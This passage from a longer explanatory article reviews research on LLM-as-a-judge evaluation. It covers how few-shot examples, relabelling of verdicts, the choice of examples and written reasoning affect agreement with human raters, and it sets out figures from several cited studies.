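| GPT-4 | Few-shot | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Zero-shot | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Few-shot | 55.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% |
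| Claude v1 | Zero-shot | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude v1 | Few-shot | 63.7% | 21.2% | 11.2% |

GPT-4 became consistent on 10 more of the 80 pairs. GPT-3.5 improved less, and it went from favoring the first answer to favoring the second. But Zheng and colleagues found that the few-shot GPT-4 judge agreed with human judges, mostly graduate students, about as often as the zero-shot one did. The longer prompt also cost four times as much, so they kept the zero-shot version.

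It's easy to see how this can happen with 100 made-up pairs. When a judge simply picks whichever answer comes first, it matches people in one of the two orders, so on average it gets half of those pairs right. If examples make it consistent on 20 more pairs, but it settles on the better answer in only 10 of them, nothing is gained:

| | Consistent and matches people | Consistent but doesn't match | Depends on the order | Average agreement |
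|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 48 | 12 | 40 | 68% |
| With examples | 58 | 22 | 20 | 68% |

There are two more specific reasons not to expect a gain in this experiment. First, GPT-4 had written the verdicts in the examples, so they contained no new information about human preferences. Second, the consistency test used nearly identical answers, where the order of the answers matters most, while the comparison with people used answers from six models of very different quality, where order matters much less. With the zero-shot prompt, GPT-4 was already consistent on 98.8% of pairs comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA 13B.

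A more recent experiment, in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), separates random variation from missing information. GPT-5.4 scored four answers to each question from 1 to 10, and was correct if the best answer alone got the highest score. Lail and Markham then added one example to the prompt, along with the score a model had given it earlier.

| Addition to the prompt | Accuracy, one score per answer | Accuracy, average of eight scores |
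|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| One example of a bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One sentence saying what to look for | 74.7% | 83.6% |

An example from an unrelated category helped as much as a good answer from the same category, with both giving 72.4%. The example therefore probably did little more than make the judge use the scale more consistently. Averaging eight scores improves consistency more, and the example added almost nothing once scores were averaged. The written criterion still added about two points, which suggests that it gave the judge information that repeated scoring could not.

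### Relabelling the judge's verdicts

If a judge uses the scale differently from people, a developer can correct its verdicts afterwards instead of changing the prompt. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with graded examples on 29 tasks, nearly all from JUDGE-BENCH, using Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B as judges.

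They represent each verdict as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the chosen label. The judge's rows form a matrix Z and the human rows form a matrix Y. A linear mapping W then comes from a standard least-squares formula:

W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a tiny constant (10⁻⁶) that prevents division by zero. Because each row of Z has only one 1, the formula reduces to counting. The entry for judge label j and human label k is almost exactly the share of the judge's j-labelled items that people labelled k. For a new item, the method outputs the human label with the largest share for the judge's label.

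Suppose a judge calls 10 answers "fair" and 20 answers "good", and people labelled the same 30 answers as follows:

| Judge's label | People: poor | People: fair | People: good | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair (10 answers) | 7 (0.70) | 2 (0.20) | 1 (0.10) | Poor |
| Good (20 answers) | 2 (0.10) | 11 (0.55) | 7 (0.35) | Fair |

The judge originally matched people on 2 + 7 = 9 answers, or 30%. After relabelling, it matches them on 7 + 11 = 18, or 60%. But it now labels no answers "good", although people gave eight answers that label. Relabelling can rename or merge the judge's categories, but it can't separate answers the judge gave the same label.

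In the real experiment, van den Burg and colleagues fitted the mapping on 100 labelled items per task and tested it on 300 others, or used a quarter and three quarters of the smaller datasets. For the few-shot prompt, they added one example for each label, chosen from items on which the human raters agreed. This table shows accuracy against the human labels on some of the tasks:

| Task | Claude: plain | Claude: examples | Claude: mapping | Mixtral: plain | Mixtral: examples | Mixtral: mapping |
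|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, fluency | 4.5% | 35.6% | 79.7% | 3.3% | 8.9% | 79.7% |
| SummEval, consistency | 83.6% | 75.0% | 85.4% | 68.8% | 12.0% | 84.4% |
| Medical safety, type of response | 5.6% | 8.6% | 79.9% | 11.0% | 11.6% | 68.1% |
| Translation quality | 19.5% | 15.3% | 26.7% | 17.6% | 16.1% | 25.1% |
| Which answer follows the instruction | 85.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% | 77.2% | 71.8% | 77.2% |

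Across all 29 tasks, examples raised average accuracy by 0.8 points for Claude and 1.1 for Mixtral, and lowered it by 1.4 for Llama. Claude's gain came entirely from SummEval fluency, where its accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.57%. Its average on the other 28 tasks fell slightly.

The mapping did much better. Claude's average accuracy rose from 52.1% to 62.5%, with a median gain of about five percentage points. Van den Burg and colleagues report an average improvement of 142%, but that figure is a poor summary because it averages relative gains, in which a rise from 4.5% to 79.7% counts as more than 1,600%.

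Claude's average was 62.8% with both the examples and the mapping, and 62.5% with the mapping alone. If the examples had helped Claude tell good work from bad, some of that benefit should have remained after the mapping. Much of the mismatch seems to have come from how the judge used the labels, and one example per label seems to have done little to correct this or to help the judge tell items apart.

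Some of the mapping's gains may not reflect better judgment, though. On SummEval fluency, all three judges ended up at about 80% accuracy regardless of where they started, probably because experts gave about 80% of the summaries the same score and the mapping learned to output that score almost every time. Van den Burg and colleagues report only accuracy, not kappa, which would be close to zero for such a judge, so it's unclear how many of their gains have the same cause.

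The comparison also put the examples at a disadvantage. The mapping used up to 100 labels per task, while the prompt contained only one example per label. The examples were probably clear cases, because human raters had agreed on them, and clear cases show little about the boundary between a 3 and a 4. *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (2026) suggests that much unreliable grading comes from examples that leave such borderline cases unclear.

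Other studies disagree about which method is better. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) also found that examples did poorly compared with fitted corrections. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that rescaling was unreliable with fewer than about 40 human ratings, and that showing the judge those rated items as examples worked better.

### How examples mislead

A model may copy the labels in its prompt without learning the standard behind them. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured this in GPT-3, using four film reviews labelled positive or negative as examples. The model was biased towards the more common label in the examples and towards the label that came last. With three positive examples followed by one negative, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Reordering the examples could move its accuracy from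 54% to 93%.

Zhao and colleagues found that such biases mostly shift the model's cutoff. With one prompt, GPT-3 called too many reviews positive. When the researchers raised the probability required for a "positive" label from 0.50 to 0.68, its accuracy was 94%. The model could tell the reviews apart quite well but used the wrong cutoff, much like the judges that improved after relabelling.

In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) found a similar bias in an LLM judge. They had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer, and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. Two graduate-level annotators had labelled the same 200 answers, and another language model settled their disagreements. By these labels, 56.5% of the answers matched the reference.

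| Passes and fails among the examples | Judge passed | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass, 3 fails | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 0.36 |
| 2 passes, 2 fails (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.17 |
| 2 passes, 2 fails (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 0.30 |
| 3 passes, 1 fail | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 0.20 |

The judge became extremely lenient when most of its examples were passing, but it did not become strict when most were failing. A second dataset showed the same pattern, with the judge's pass rate at 83.0% and the human rate at 63.5%. This matters because developers often choose good answers as examples.

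Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to pass answers, so passing examples push it further while failing ones only offset that tendency. Their figures barely support this, since with balanced examples the judge passed slightly fewer answers than people did. The evidence for a one-sided effect is also weak, because it comes from one small judge and a single set of mostly passing examples, which also had a different mix of question types. The lowest kappa in the table came from a balanced set, so balanced examples don't guarantee good verdicts.

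Judges may also copy labels from examples that merely look similar to the item they are grading. To test how far such copying could go, Mishra and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple program that found the examples closest in wording and meaning to each text and gave the text their most common label. On two of the three datasets, this program achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral got from adding the same examples to its definitions. This doesn't prove that Mistral was copying, but it could have made most of this improvement without understanding the categories any better. Copying is risky in grading because a medical answer with a single wrong dose can be dangerous and still resemble the good examples.

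Examples and fitted mappings can both make a judge copy one person's habits. In the medical safety data, a nurse often chose "not medical" where the models chose "non-serious". The mapping learned to replace "non-serious" with "not medical", which raised Claude's accuracy from 5.6% to 79.9%. If other nurses would have used "non-serious", this correction made the judge worse. Held-out labels from the same nurse can't reveal the problem because they contain the same habit, so a developer would need labels from a second nurse to check. One example per label barely changed Claude's verdicts on this data, but the swapped labels in Mishra and colleagues' experiment show that examples can pass on such a habit too.

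## How many examples, and which ones?

Most of the experiments described so far used between one and 16 graded examples, and many picked them at random. A longer or better chosen set might help more. The evidence suggests that the first few examples bring most of the gain and that the choice of examples matters a good deal. However, much of this evidence comes from small models, and only some of it uses expert labels.

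### From one example to hundreds

Omar and colleagues repeated their few-shot test on five of their 20 datasets, using between zero and 15 randomly chosen examples. For each number of examples, they computed how far each judge was above or below the threshold for replacing a person on the panel. In most cases, this distance changed little beyond three to five examples, and only four pass-or-fail results changed after the fifth example.

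Two datasets were exceptions. On EPIC, where people decide whether a text is ironic, the results depended more on the number of examples. On SOMOS, where people rate how natural synthetic speech sounds, two of the Gemini models kept improving up to 15 examples. But people hardly agree on these datasets, with an alpha of 0.20 for irony and 0.05 for speech, so improvements are hard to interpret. The first five examples raised the alpha of the SOMOS panel that included Gemini 3.1 Pro from −0.14 to 0.03, which is still roughly chance-level agreement.

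Models can read far more than 15 examples at once. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, tried up to 512. GPT-4o scored another model's answers to 200 school maths problems from 1 to 10, with a new random set of examples for each answer. They compared two kinds of prompt:

- In one, every example had a question, an answer, a score and a written reason for the score.
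- In the other, the added examples had only a question and an answer. Four complete examples followed to show the format.

Without examples, two runs of the same judge gave different scores to nearly half of the answers. With complete examples, the two runs matched more often as examples were added, up to around 256. Adding examples without scores made almost no difference. Song and colleagues then had GPT-4o compare the written evaluations from the zero-shot and many-shot prompts. It preferred the many-shot ones, and this preference was still growing at 512 examples.

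Neither result shows that the judge came closer to human judgments. GPT-4o itself wrote all the scores and reasons in the examples, and it also decided which evaluations were better. A judge shown hundreds of its own earlier scores will probably repeat its usual scoring patterns, good or bad. Song and colleagues argue that consistency is enough because fully accurate scores are so hard to get. But in the MT-Bench experiment, three examples made GPT-4 more consistent without bringing it closer to human verdicts. Maths problems have known answers, so the researchers could also have checked whether correct answers got higher scores, but they don't report this. The study therefore doesn't show whether hundreds of expert-graded examples would help.

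### Examples from the same question

Search engine evaluation is a good test of where examples should come from. People judge which documents are relevant to a query, and LLM judges now do some of this work. Each query has its own standard of relevance, just as each exam question has its own standard for a good answer. An example from another query mostly shows the judge what the task is, but one from the same query also shows part of that standard.

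*Context Example Selection for LLM Generated Relevance Assessments* (McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald, 2025) compared seven ways of selecting examples for this task. According to *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026), it recommended using many examples from the query being judged. However, the study tested only one small Llama model.

In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, Otero and Parapar (2026) varied the number and labels of same-query examples. Their judge was also a single small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their collections were DL-19 and DL-20, which contain short passages, and TREC-8, which contains much longer documents. The table shows F1, which is high only if the judge finds most of the relevant documents and is usually right when it calls a document relevant.

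| Examples in the prompt | DL-19 | DL-20 | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.760 | 0.663 | 0.515 |
| 1 random | 0.835 | 0.778 | 0.697 |
| 3 random | 0.856 | 0.816 | 0.727 |
| 1 relevant | 0.865 | 0.838 | 0.768 |
| 3 relevant | 0.875 | 0.849 | 0.732 |
| All available | 0.889 | 0.877 | 0.747 |
| All relevant ones | 0.874 | 0.847 | 0.654 |
| All non-relevant ones | 0.814 | 0.782 | 0.785 |

The last three rows come from a separate run whose zero-shot scores were up to 0.02 higher, so small differences between those rows and the others mean little.

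These gains are much larger than the average gains in Omar and colleagues' experiments, probably because the examples showed what this particular query was looking for, which the plain prompt left open. A single random example brought at least three quarters of the improvement that three did. Using every available example helped a little more on the short passages, which fits the advice to use many.

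On the long documents, a prompt with one relevant example scored 0.768, while a prompt with all the relevant examples scored only 0.654. Otero and Parapar attribute the drop to prompt length, since a small model has trouble attending to several full documents at once. But length can't fully explain it, because a prompt with all the non-relevant documents did best on TREC-8. The model's leniency may also contribute. In a zero-shot test by Saha and colleagues, the same Llama model wrongly accepted about 70% of the non-relevant Wikipedia articles that search systems had ranked highest. A prompt full of relevant examples could increase this leniency, and one full of non-relevant examples could offset it.

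The choice of example also mattered for the same query. Otero and Parapar made ten random draws of one example for each DL-19 query, and for many queries the score varied substantially between draws. A developer who tries one random set and finds no benefit may have drawn a poor set.

They also compared two ways of choosing which documents people should label. In one, people judged the top three documents from each search system. In the other, which follows McKechnie and colleagues, they judged a 10% sample with the same share of relevant documents as the full collection. With three relevant examples on DL-19, the first method scored 0.875 and the second 0.738. But the zero-shot scores, from prompts with no examples, were already 0.760 and 0.573, so better examples can't explain most of the gap. It probably arises because the final labels include the human ones, which count as correct, and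 the top-ranked documents include many of the relevant ones. If so, all the scores in the table are somewhat inflated.

### Five ways of choosing

Few developers have graded examples for every question, so they often need to choose from a general pool. These are the main methods:

| Method | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Choose one set and show it with every item | One misleading example affects every verdict |
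| Random | Draw a new set for each item | Equally good answers may get different scores because their examples differed |
| Similarity-retrieved | For each item, find the graded items closest to it in wording or meaning | The judge may copy the labels of items that only look similar |
| Score-balanced | Take the same number of examples for each score | Rare scores look common |
| Error-driven | Run the judge on graded items and add the ones it got wrong, with the correct verdict | Mistakes in the human labels end up in the prompt |

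A developer can combine these, for instance by drawing a random set once and then keeping it fixed.

A fixed random set of examples worked better than retrieved examples in *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses "lazy thinking" to mean dismissing a research paper with a stock complaint, such as calling it "not novel" without citing earlier work. PhD students with reviewing experience labelled passages from real reviews with 16 types of lazy thinking, or as unproblematic or unclear. Seven open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters then did the same task on 50 passages, with one, two or three examples.

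The researchers tried three retrieval methods. One matched shared words, giving rare words more weight. Another compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The third penalised examples it had already selected, which makes the choice more varied. The fixed random set did better than all three, and adding a second or third example didn't help.

With one fixed example, the models' accuracy at naming the exact type rose by 1 to 13 percentage points over the zero-shot prompt, and their accuracy at deciding whether a passage was lazy at all rose by 2 to 21 points. Purkayastha and colleagues suggest that the models learned the answer format more than the task. This is plausible because the scoring program checked for the exact category names, and a model that has seen one correctly formatted answer is more likely to use those names.

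This is weak evidence against retrieval in general. With 50 test passages, each passage accounts for two percentage points. The examples came from earlier rounds of labelling that covered only about 50 passages, so many test passages probably had no close match. Retrieval worked well on the political texts used by Mishra and colleagues, though much of that gain could have come from copying labels. A fixed set also gives every item the same prompt, which makes the scores easier to compare and defend.

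**Balanced or skewed.** Saha and colleagues tested several sets of six examples on a harder version of relevance judging. The model had to copy out the parts of a Wikipedia article that answered a query, and the researchers compared these with the parts people had highlighted. All the examples came from other queries.

The first tests used three fixed sets of examples, one made up of short articles, one of medium-length articles and one of long articles. For Llama 3.1 8B, the long articles gave the highest F1 when every query counted equally. For GPT-4.1 mini, the same set gave the lowest F1 on one of the two collections. The best set for Llama also depended on the averaging method, since the short articles scored highest when every article, rather than every query, counted equally. A set that suits one model may not suit another, so a developer who changes models should test the examples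 again.

They then picked out the hard articles, on which neither model had achieved a precision above 0.2 with any of the three sets. Precision here is the share of the model's selected text that people had also highlighted. GPT-4o mini tried these articles with examples chosen by how much of each article was relevant:

| Examples | Precision, 2009 collection | Precision, 2010 collection |
|---|---|---|
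| Best of the three fixed sets | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Balanced mix | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Only articles with a small relevant share | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Only articles with a large relevant share | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The skewed set with small relevant shares clearly did best, and the balanced mix did no better than the best fixed set. Saha and colleagues argue that the skewed examples taught the model to pick out a short passage from a lot of related text, which it had been failing to do. A simpler possibility is that examples with short highlights make a model highlight less, which would raise precision but might make it miss more of the relevant text. The comparison measures only precision, and only on hard articles, so the same set could do harm on ordinary ones.

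**Adding the judge's mistakes.** If examples should show the judge what it gets wrong, the direct method is to collect its errors. Hasanbeig, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *ALLURE*, did this with GPT-4 in an early experiment:

1. GPT-4 marks answers as right or wrong.
2. A program compares its verdicts with the known correct answers and picks out the mistakes.
3. Each mistake becomes an example with the correct verdict.
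4. A person checks the example.
5. The example goes into the prompt for later answers.

The answers came from eight language models solving route-planning puzzles. GPT-4 had marked "1, Left, 2" wrong because the expected answer was "1, 2", although "left" only named the path between the two rooms. After the researchers added a similar case, "3, Left, 6", with the verdict "correct", GPT-4 marked the first answer correct too. An instruction to ignore path names might have worked equally well, but someone would have had to notice the problem first. So it is useful to look through a judge's mistakes even if none of them end up in the prompt.

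The judge's performance on 504 answers fell as the number of examples grew to about 30, then improved at 45. The kinds of mistakes the examples covered seem to have mattered more than the number of examples. Hasanbeig and colleagues sorted the judge's mistakes into five types, such as being fooled by a partly correct answer or by a long argument. GPT-4 made 19 errors when the prompt included examples of all five types. It made 62 without the examples in which keywords from the puzzle had misled it, and 23 without those involving long arguments.

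These figures may overstate the benefit. The examples came from mistakes on the same puzzles, and the paper describes no separate test set, so GPT-4 may have seen corrected versions of some of the answers it was marking. The task also had a known correct answer, unlike most expert grading. In a second experiment, GPT-4 checked news summaries for factual errors, and its accuracy against human labels improved with four or more examples.

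The human check in step 4 matters more in expert grading than it did here, because some of the judge's apparent mistakes will be the experts' own. Suppose an expert grades 100 answers and gets five wrong. If the judge gets those five right and 15 others wrong, it disagrees with the expert on 20 answers. Adding all 20 to the prompt with the expert's grades would mean that 25% of the added examples were mislabeled, compared with 5% of the expert's grades overall. A second expert should therefore check each case before it goes into the prompt.

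### Borderline cases, reasons and order

Borderline examples should help a judge more than clear ones, because it would probably grade most clear cases correctly without any examples. The results of Saha and colleagues and of Hasanbeig and colleagues support choosing examples from the area where the judge fails, but neither study directly compared borderline with clear cases or used a graded scale.

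A borderline example is useful only if its score is reliable. If one teacher gives an answer a 3 and another gives it a 4, showing it to the judge as a 4 mostly reflects which teacher graded it. A reasonable approach is to have two experts grade the candidates separately, discuss the ones they disagree on, and keep a pair of similar answers that both place on opposite sides of a score boundary.

Including experts' reasons for their scores could make such examples more informative. If a pupil's answer about summer gets a 4, the score alone doesn't show whether the pupil lost the point for leaving out longer days or for a clumsy sentence. Song and colleagues' experiment can't show whether reasons help, because the examples without reasons also had no scores, and the reasons came from GPT-4o rather than experts.

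Otero and Parapar tested something close to this. They had a model read the judged documents for each query and write a description of what made a document relevant. The judge then saw only the description. This table compares it with showing the documents themselves, using figures from the same run:

| Prompt | DL-19 | DL-20 | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.777 | 0.687 | 0.520 |
| All judged documents as examples | 0.889 | 0.877 | 0.747 |
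| Description written from the relevant documents | 0.877 | 0.824 | 0.827 |
| Description written by people for the original collection | – | – | 0.766 |

The examples did better than the model's description on short passages but worse on long documents, where the model's description also did better than the human-written one. Adding one to three examples to the model's description raised F1 on DL-20, to at most 0.849, and lowered it on the other two collections. These results all come from one small judge, and a larger model might handle long examples better. Still, for long work such as essays or legal memos, it seems worth trying a short summary of the experts' reasons before pasting in several complete documents.

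The best mix of labels depends on how many examples there are. With one to three, relevant documents were better than random ones in every collection, probably because a random non-relevant document gives little information about what would be relevant to the query. With all the examples, a mix of both labels was better than relevant documents alone. For pass-or-fail grading, a set of mostly passing examples is risky because it made Ahmad and colleagues' judge too lenient. On a longer scale, a developer can use one or two examples per score and add a sentence on how often experts give each score.

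Recent studies offer less evidence on the order of examples. Zhao and colleagues found large effects in GPT-3, but current models may be less sensitive. Otero and Parapar suggest that models overlook examples in the middle of a long prompt, but they didn't test this by varying the order. A particular judge is easy to check by running the same examples in three or four orders and measuring agreement with held-out labels each time. If agreement varies by as much as the examples seemed to add, the apparent gain may be due to a lucky order.

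## What does written reasoning do to a score?

Instructing a judge to reason lets it work things out, such as whether a sum is right, before it gives a score, but adds no new information about experts' standards. The instruction also tends to make the judge more certain of its score, which can hide small differences in quality.

### Five forms of reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it. An explanation can therefore influence a score only if it comes first. Researchers use the term "chain-of-thought" for several kinds of prompt, and in some of them the judge writes nothing about the item before scoring it. This table applies five common forms to the science teacher's question about summer:

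| Form | What the judge writes | Does it discuss this pupil's answer before scoring? |
|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | Whatever seems relevant about the answer, then a score | Yes |
| Steps written in advance | A general grading procedure, once, then only a score for each pupil | No |
| Criterion by criterion | A note on the science, one on completeness and one on clarity, then a score | Yes |
| Solve first | Its own explanation of why summer is warmer, then a comparison and a score | Yes |
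| Score first | A score, then an explanation of it | No |

*PopAlign* (2024) uses a solve-first judge prompt. GPT-4 must begin by "generating your own answer to the prompt", then compare two assistants' answers with its own and correct their mistakes. This should help when the judge can solve the problem, but a judge that can't may mark down a correct answer for disagreeing with its own wrong one.

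### G-Eval's steps and its weighted score

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, made the second form popular. Their method works as follows:

1. The researcher gives the model a description of the task and a criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary from 1 to 5, followed by the words "Evaluation Steps:".
2. The model completes the list. For coherence, it wrote that a judge should find the article's main points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and then assign a score.
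3. These steps go into the prompt for every summary, and the model replies with a score only.
4. The final score is an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one.

The last step deals with two problems. Judges tend to give most items the same score, and they reply in whole numbers even when asked for decimals, so many items tie. If p(s) is the probability of score s, the weighted score is

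score = Σ p(s) × s

If a judge gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, its final score is the weighted average, 4.4. OpenAI didn't provide GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 scores for each summary.

They then removed parts of the method and measured the average Spearman correlation with human ratings on SummEval, the collection of news summaries:

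| Version of G-Eval with GPT-4 | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.514 |
| Without the steps | 0.500 |
| Without the probability weighting | 0.502 |
| Only a request for a score from 1 to 5 | 0.479 |

The steps added just 0.014 to the correlation, even though they are why the method is known as chain-of-thought judging. The weighting added about as much for GPT-4 and more for GPT-3.5, whose correlation rose from 0.346 to 0.401. Researchers still use the weighting. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, GPT-4o rates answers from 0 to 100, and the final score is the weighted average.

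### Explaining before or after the score

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested whether the steps were responsible for the improvement. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, rate the 1,600 summaries in SummEval and 360 replies from Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations. They averaged 20 sampled ratings for each item.

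They also changed how the prompt asked for the rating. The "score only" prompt allowed nothing but a number, as in G-Eval. The "open question" prompt asked, for instance, how coherent the summary was on a scale of 1 to 5, without restricting the reply. The last two prompts asked for an explanation after or before the rating. This table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings on SummEval:

| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
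|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, with steps | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 | 0.39 |
| Score only, no steps | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.35 |
| Open question | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 | 0.43 |
| Rate, then explain | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.50 |
| Analyze, then rate | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.52 |

The steps raised the correlation with human ratings on three qualities and lowered it on fluency. On Topical-Chat, they made no significant difference on three of the four qualities and lowered the correlation on the fourth. Chiang and Lee suggest the steps didn't help there because they often just paraphrase the criteria. Chiang and Lee also couldn't reproduce G-Eval's published correlations from its released outputs.

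Asking for an explanation helped much more than the steps did, but most of the gain can't have come from the reasoning itself. The average correlation rose from 0.35 with the score-only prompt to 0.43 with the open question, even though the model usually answered both with a bare number. It rose to 0.50 when the model had to explain its rating afterwards, too late for the explanation to affect the rating. Moving the analysis before the rating added only about 0.03 more.

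Chiang and Lee think that a model told to explain its rating gives one that is easy to justify, and that such ratings tend to be closer to people's. They didn't test this, and the prompts' wording may be a simpler explanation. In either case, comparing "score only" with "reason, then score" can make reasoning look more useful than it is. A fairer comparison would include a prompt that asks for the explanation after the score.

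The Topical-Chat results are less clear. The paper reports correlations calculated in two ways. The figures for the analyze-first prompt are identical in both, while those for every other prompt differ, so one of the two identical sets is probably a copying error.

### How reasoning narrows the range of scores

Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5 without reasoning, and answer A is the better one. The judge gives the possible scores these probabilities:

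| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Likeliest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 4 | 3.65 |
| Answer B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.25 |

The most likely score is 4 for both A and B, so a developer who reads only that score sees a tie. The means differ by 0.40, mainly because the judge assigns some probability to a 5 for A but little to a 5 for B.

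Now suppose the judge reasons first and describes each answer as "mostly correct, with one omission". After that sentence, a 4 is almost certain. If the probability of a 4 rises to 0.98 for both answers, with 0.01 each on 3 and 5, both means are exactly 4. The reasoning has erased the difference in the judge's uncertainty about the two answers.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this effect with four judges. GPT-4o was the strongest, and the others were three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, which its developers trained specifically for evaluation. The judges saw pairs of answers from two sources:

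- RewardBench has 2,985 pairs covering chat, deceptive or difficult chat, safety, and reasoning (maths and code), with one answer in each pair labelled as better.
- MT-Bench supplied 1,132 pairs on which all the human judges had agreed.

The judge gave a short explanation before its verdict when it had the reasoning prompt, and only the verdict otherwise. Wang and colleagues read the probability of each possible verdict and used either the most likely verdict or the mean. A correct choice counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

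They tried three kinds of judging. The judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, scored both answers in one prompt, or simply named the better answer. When it gave scores and the researchers took the mean, judges without reasoning did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. Fifteen of those wins came from 20 comparisons with separate scoring, and the other 15 came from 20 with joint scoring. Naming the winner gave a different result. This table shows accuracy in percent without and with reasoning, using the mean:

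| Judge | Separate scores, RewardBench | Separate scores, MT-Bench | Naming the winner, RewardBench | Naming the winner, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 → 87.4 | 83.2 → 83.6 | 90.5 → 88.6 | 85.9 → 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3 → 72.7 | 81.5 → 78.7 | 68.6 → 74.2 | 76.5 → 80.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1 → 63.8 | 74.0 → 62.6 | 59.1 → 63.9 | 65.5 → 73.5 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 75.2 → 64.6 | 81.6 → 72.1 | 48.8 → 69.7 | 33.4 → 75.4 |

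Reasoning lowered the small models' accuracy by 3 to 11 points when they scored answers separately, but raised it by at least 3 points when they named the winner. Wang and colleagues believe that comparing two answers is hard for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of information about the model's uncertainty. The huge gain for Prometheus is misleading, though, because its accuracy without reasoning, 33.4%, is worse than guessing. Prometheus was trained to write feedback before a verdict, so it was probably failing at the format rather than judging badly.

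For GPT-4o, reasoning hardly mattered with separate scores, and when it named the winner, reasoning hurt on one dataset and helped on the other.

Reasoning did narrow the range of scores. Wang and colleagues report the average standard deviation of each judge's score probabilities for GPT-4o and Llama. Converted to points on the 1-to-9 scale, the figures for separate scoring are:

| Judge and dataset | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
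|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 0.74 | 0.54 |

However, the lost spread can't fully explain the lower accuracy. GPT-4o lost more of its spread than Llama, but its accuracy barely changed, while Llama's fell by 6.6 points on RewardBench. Reasoning may improve a strong model's judgment enough to make up for the lost spread, while a small model may also introduce mistakes as it reasons.

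Reasoning lowers accuracy much less when only the likeliest score is used. Averaged over the four judges on RewardBench, reasoning with separate scores lowered accuracy by 6.5 points when the researchers took the mean, but by only 1.4 points when they took the likeliest score. With the likeliest score, reasoning slightly raised GPT-4o's accuracy, from 84.0% to 85.1% on RewardBench and from 80.5% to 81.9% on MT-Bench. But GPT-4o was more accurate still when they took the mean without reasoning, at 88.0% and 83.2%.

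Ties explain most of the difference in accuracy between the mean and the most likely score. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean reached 72% accuracy on those pairs. With reasoning, fewer pairs tied (13%), but the mean carried less information for breaking those ties and reached only 64% accuracy on them.

Written reasoning can also make a judge overconfident. When GPT-4o named the winner on MT-Bench, reasoning raised its accuracy from 85.9% to 87.3%. But its mean squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, rose from 0.101 to 0.136. That measure also covers pairs that people disagreed on, where a confident verdict is often unjustified.

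Writing intermediate judgments can make an LLM judge less accurate, just as writing explanations can. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank several answers, either directly or after writing a verdict on every pair. Direct ranking was more accurate on all three datasets they tried. On MT-Bench, for example, its accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 83.7% when GPT-4o judged the pairs first.

These experiments used models from 2024 and one brief reasoning prompt for each kind of judging. They also asked the models to pick the better of two answers rather than score a single answer, so the results don't show whether reasoning would help a model decide if a legal memo earns a 3 or a 4.

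### Getting the spread back

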